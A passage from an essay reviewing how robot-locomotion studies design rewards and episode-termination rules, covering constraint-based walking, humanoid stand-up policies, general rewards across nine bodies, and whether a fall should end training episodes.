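| Style, on flat ground only | Body within 0.1 radians of level, hip angle within 0.2 radians, time each foot spends in the air, two feet on the ground while moving, default pose while standing |

Counting each joint and foot separately, this comes to more than 60 constraints. The reward is short because the limits specify most of the behavior. Chane-Sane and colleagues argue that limits are easier to choose than reward weights, since a torque limit has a physical meaning and a designer shouldn't have to search for it. This argument is convincing for the motor limits but less so for the hip angle limit, which depends on the designer's preference.

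Gradual termination was essential. When any violation ended all later reward, the robot earned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from. With gradual termination, the robot earned a reward of 683 on flat ground in simulation, over four seeds, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A robot trained with another constrained learning method earned 593 and exceeded the limit 8 per cent of the time.

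They then tried three versions on a real obstacle course, making 40 attempts per obstacle with each version. The platform was 24 centimetres high, about the height of the robot's body. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style limits everywhere | 50 | 40 | 30 | 17.5 | 3.7 |
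| Style limits on flat ground only | 100 | 42.5 | 97.5 | 77.5 | 0.5 |
| Flat-ground style limits, with the speed command also a limit | 97.5 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 1.7 |

The first two rows differ only in where the style limits apply. A robot has to tilt to climb a platform, so a preference for keeping the body level, which seems harmless on flat ground, removed most of its climbing ability when enforced everywhere.

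In the third version, the limits also define the task. The robot must stay within 0.2 metres per second of its commanded speed, and larger deviations reduce future reward like any other violation. This version had the highest average success rate but exceeded the torque limit more often. In a further test, Chane-Sane and colleagues added a maximum body height, and the robot learned to walk in a crouch. Walker2D's minimum height discourages crawling in the same way.

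### Standing up, where a fall can't end the episode

A robot learning to stand up starts on the floor, so its designers can't use a rule that ends the episode whenever the robot is down. They have to encourage it to stay up in some other way, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did for their simulated walker.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained a Unitree G1 without any recorded motions. Every episode lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds. The robot starts lying on the ground, on a slope, or with its trunk supported by a platform or a leaning wall. The reward has 27 terms in four groups:

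| Group | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 2 | Head at least 1 metre up, body upright |
| Style | 10 | Limits on hip and knee angles, feet not too far apart, shins vertical |
| Regularisation | 9 | Low torque, smooth commands |
| After standing | 6 | Stay still, upright and at the target height |

The last group of these reward terms applies only when the base of the body is above 0.65 metres, so a robot that falls loses those rewards only until it gets up, much as in the Control Suite.

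This reward wasn't enough by itself. The robot never stood up on any of the four terrains with one value estimate for the whole reward, but it succeeded between 94 and nearly 100 per cent of the time with a separate estimate for each group. It also needed a temporary upward pull of 200 newtons, more than half its weight, once its trunk was nearly vertical. Each time the robot ended an episode with its head high enough, the software reduced the pull by 20 newtons, until it reached zero. Without the pull, the robot learned to stand only from the platform, where it didn't have to get from lying to kneeling.

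The action space changed during training too. The policy sets each target angle relative to the joint's present angle:

target = present angle + β × a

An output of zero produces no joint torque except damping, so standing isn't the default as it is in many walking tasks. When a command is issued, the controller's torque is at most its stiffness times the action bound β. For the knee, with a stiffness of 200, this maximum falls from 200 to 50 newton-metres as β shrinks from 1 to 0.25 during training, ignoring the motor's own limit. Without the shrinking bound, the robot still learned to stand, but its movements were violent.

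Terms that a designer labels "style" may also be necessary for the task. When Huang and colleagues removed the group of style terms, the success rate stayed at 99 per cent on flat ground but fell to 82 per cent on the platform, 21 per cent on the slope and zero at the wall. On the real robot, the full method succeeded in all 20 trials, while a version without a smoothness rule in the learning algorithm succeeded in 11.

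In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) split training into two rounds and found that training in a single round failed. In the first round, a simulated G1 started from one standard lying pose, with some standing poses mixed in, and learned to get up with few restrictions on how it moved. It found a motion that took less than a second, which would be unsafe on hardware. They slowed the motion down eightfold, and in the second round trained a new policy to follow it from thousands of random lying poses, with strong penalties for abrupt movement.

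The random poses were important. A policy trained from one pose got up from 65 per cent of the face-up test poses in simulation, compared with 95 per cent for the full method. For rolling over from face down, the figures were 37 and 94 per cent. On six real surfaces, including snow and muddy grass, the full method got the robot up in 78.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 41.7 per cent for the manufacturer's hand-written routine.

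He and colleagues also tested a simpler reward from *Learning to Get Up* (2022), a study of animated characters in which each episode starts with a limp fall from 1.5 metres. In simulation, the robot trained with this reward got up from 93 per cent of the face-up poses. But its commands were about ten times as jerky as those of the full method, and it kept jumping after standing up. The simpler reward was enough for animated characters, which have no physical motors that could overheat.

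More recent projects train one policy to walk, fall, get up and carry on. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 64.5-kilogram humanoid. The robot earns rewards for following commands when its torso is roughly vertical and at least 0.9 metres up, and otherwise for raising its torso. Like Walker2D, *ReLoco* has a height limit, but crossing it changes the reward formula instead of ending the episode. Perfect walking earns up to 3.9 from the positive task terms and recovery at most 1, so the robot gains by getting up. Training also uses recorded motions, fallen starting poses and temporary assistance. In simulation, the policy got up in 96.8 per cent of trials. *UniReLo* (2026) likewise treats recovery as part of continuing to follow commands.

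These projects show that designers can do without a fall rule, but they replaced that one line of code with dozens of reward terms, staged rewards, artificial support and a wide range of starting poses. Getting up is also a harder task than walking, so not all of this extra work replaces the missing rule.

### One set of rewards for nine bodies

Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, provide the best counterexample among these reports. They used the same rewards, algorithm and settings for nine legged bodies with two, three, four or six legs, two of them on skates. Their reward for walking is

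torso speed + 0.5 × average forward speed of the feet + 0.1 × uprightness

where the speeds are those in the desired direction. Uprightness is 1 for a level torso and close to 0 for one that leans 0.4 radians. Being level is therefore worth only as much as a tenth of a metre per second of torso speed.

Hafner and colleagues describe no rule that ends an episode after a fall. Each episode lasts 800 steps, or 20 seconds, so a robot that falls early has to get up or miss most of the reward. All three two-legged bodies without skates still learned to walk forwards, at 1.20 to 1.45 metres per second, after about 1,100 to 1,200 episodes. The bodies on skates learned to skate, and one humanoid learned to swing its arms, though no reward term described either behaviour. The walking results are direct evidence that a simple reward can produce two-legged walking without early termination.

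The other settings still reflect some of the designers' intent. Every episode starts with the robot standing in a default pose. The policy commands target angles within a permitted range around that pose, and a filter averages the last five commands, which keeps the motion smooth without a reward for smoothness. To count as walking successfully, a robot had to move at 0.1 metres per second or faster and lean no more than 0.4 radians. But these choices, like the reward, followed one scheme for every body, so nobody adjusted them until a particular gait looked right. The scheme's one clear failure was the three-legged body, which reached only 0.01 metres per second.

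Hafner and colleagues also trained a real four-legged robot from scratch. It learned to walk at about 0.3 metres per second in 130 episodes, or 40 minutes of movement. The whole experiment took two hours because the robot had to be physically reset. A hand-designed routine returned it to its starting pose after each episode, and a person turned it round when it ran out of space. The researchers didn't train a real two-legged robot, and they write that doing so safely would need further work.

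### Is a fall really the end?

Designers can defend fall rules by arguing that the real task ends when a robot falls. If a fall breaks the robot, its later rewards are zero, so termination describes the world accurately. Under Park and colleagues' distinction, the rule would then be modelling rather than shaping.

This defence has some historical support. He et al. cite the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, in which robots fell in 26 of 46 trials and needed human help after 25 of the falls. Mahankali et al. give hardware reasons for both of their termination rules. They ended episodes when any part other than a foot made contact, to discourage damaging behaviour, and when power exceeded 800 watts, because the real robot's emergency stop kept interrupting fast runs.

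The defence is weaker for robots that can get up. The G1 in He et al. takes about six seconds to get up, which is 300 steps at 50 commands a second. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the value of everything after that to 5 per cent, so ending the episode at the fall hardly changes the objective. But this is because of the discount factor, not the damage. A warehouse owner who wants a full shift of work from the robot wouldn't regard a six-second interruption as the end of the task.

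Termination is also a crude measure of damage. Under a no-contact rule, a robot that kneels down gently loses the same future reward as one that crashes at full speed. Once a fall is unavoidable, the rule gives the policy no reason to land softly and no practice at it. A designer concerned about damage would do better to penalise impact. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) goes further, with one policy that learns to soften a fall, handle the impact and stand up again. Such a policy can learn to land only if training continues after the robot loses its balance.

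It is useful to check whether a limit comes from a measurement of the machine, as the 800-watt limit and Solo-12's torque limit do. A rule against any contact except by the feet is partly a precaution and partly a decision that the robot should walk on its feet. Walker2D has no hardware, so its height limit can't be defended as protecting hardware unless someone intends the policy for a real robot.

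### What case reports leave out

These reports don't show how much the fall rules contributed to the behavior of the robots with short reward formulas. Seo et al. tested parts of the learning algorithm, including the discount factor, but don't report removing the termination rule or any reward term. Mahankali et al. write that the power limit was necessary but give no results for training without it. Chane-Sane et al., Huang et al. and He et al. are more informative because they removed parts of their designs, but none of them compared their method with an ordinary fall rule on the same robot.

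Reports of failures on hardware are harder to find than reports of successes. Seo and colleagues show both humanoids walking but give no number of trials or falls. Mahankali and colleagues didn't run their fastest ordinary PPO policies on the robot because the simulated behaviour looked unsafe, a sensible human judgement that neither reward term expressed. The reports on standing up are more open about failures. Huang and colleagues describe collisions with nearby objects, and worse results when they trained on face-up and face-down starts together. He and colleagues show their robot slipping on snow and mention that it sometimes raises its hands unnaturally for balance.

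These reports are also subject to a selection effect. A team that tries a two-term reward, fails, and then adds ten terms will probably publish the twelve-term version without mentioning the first attempt. Reports of short formulas therefore come mostly from robots and settings where a short formula worked.
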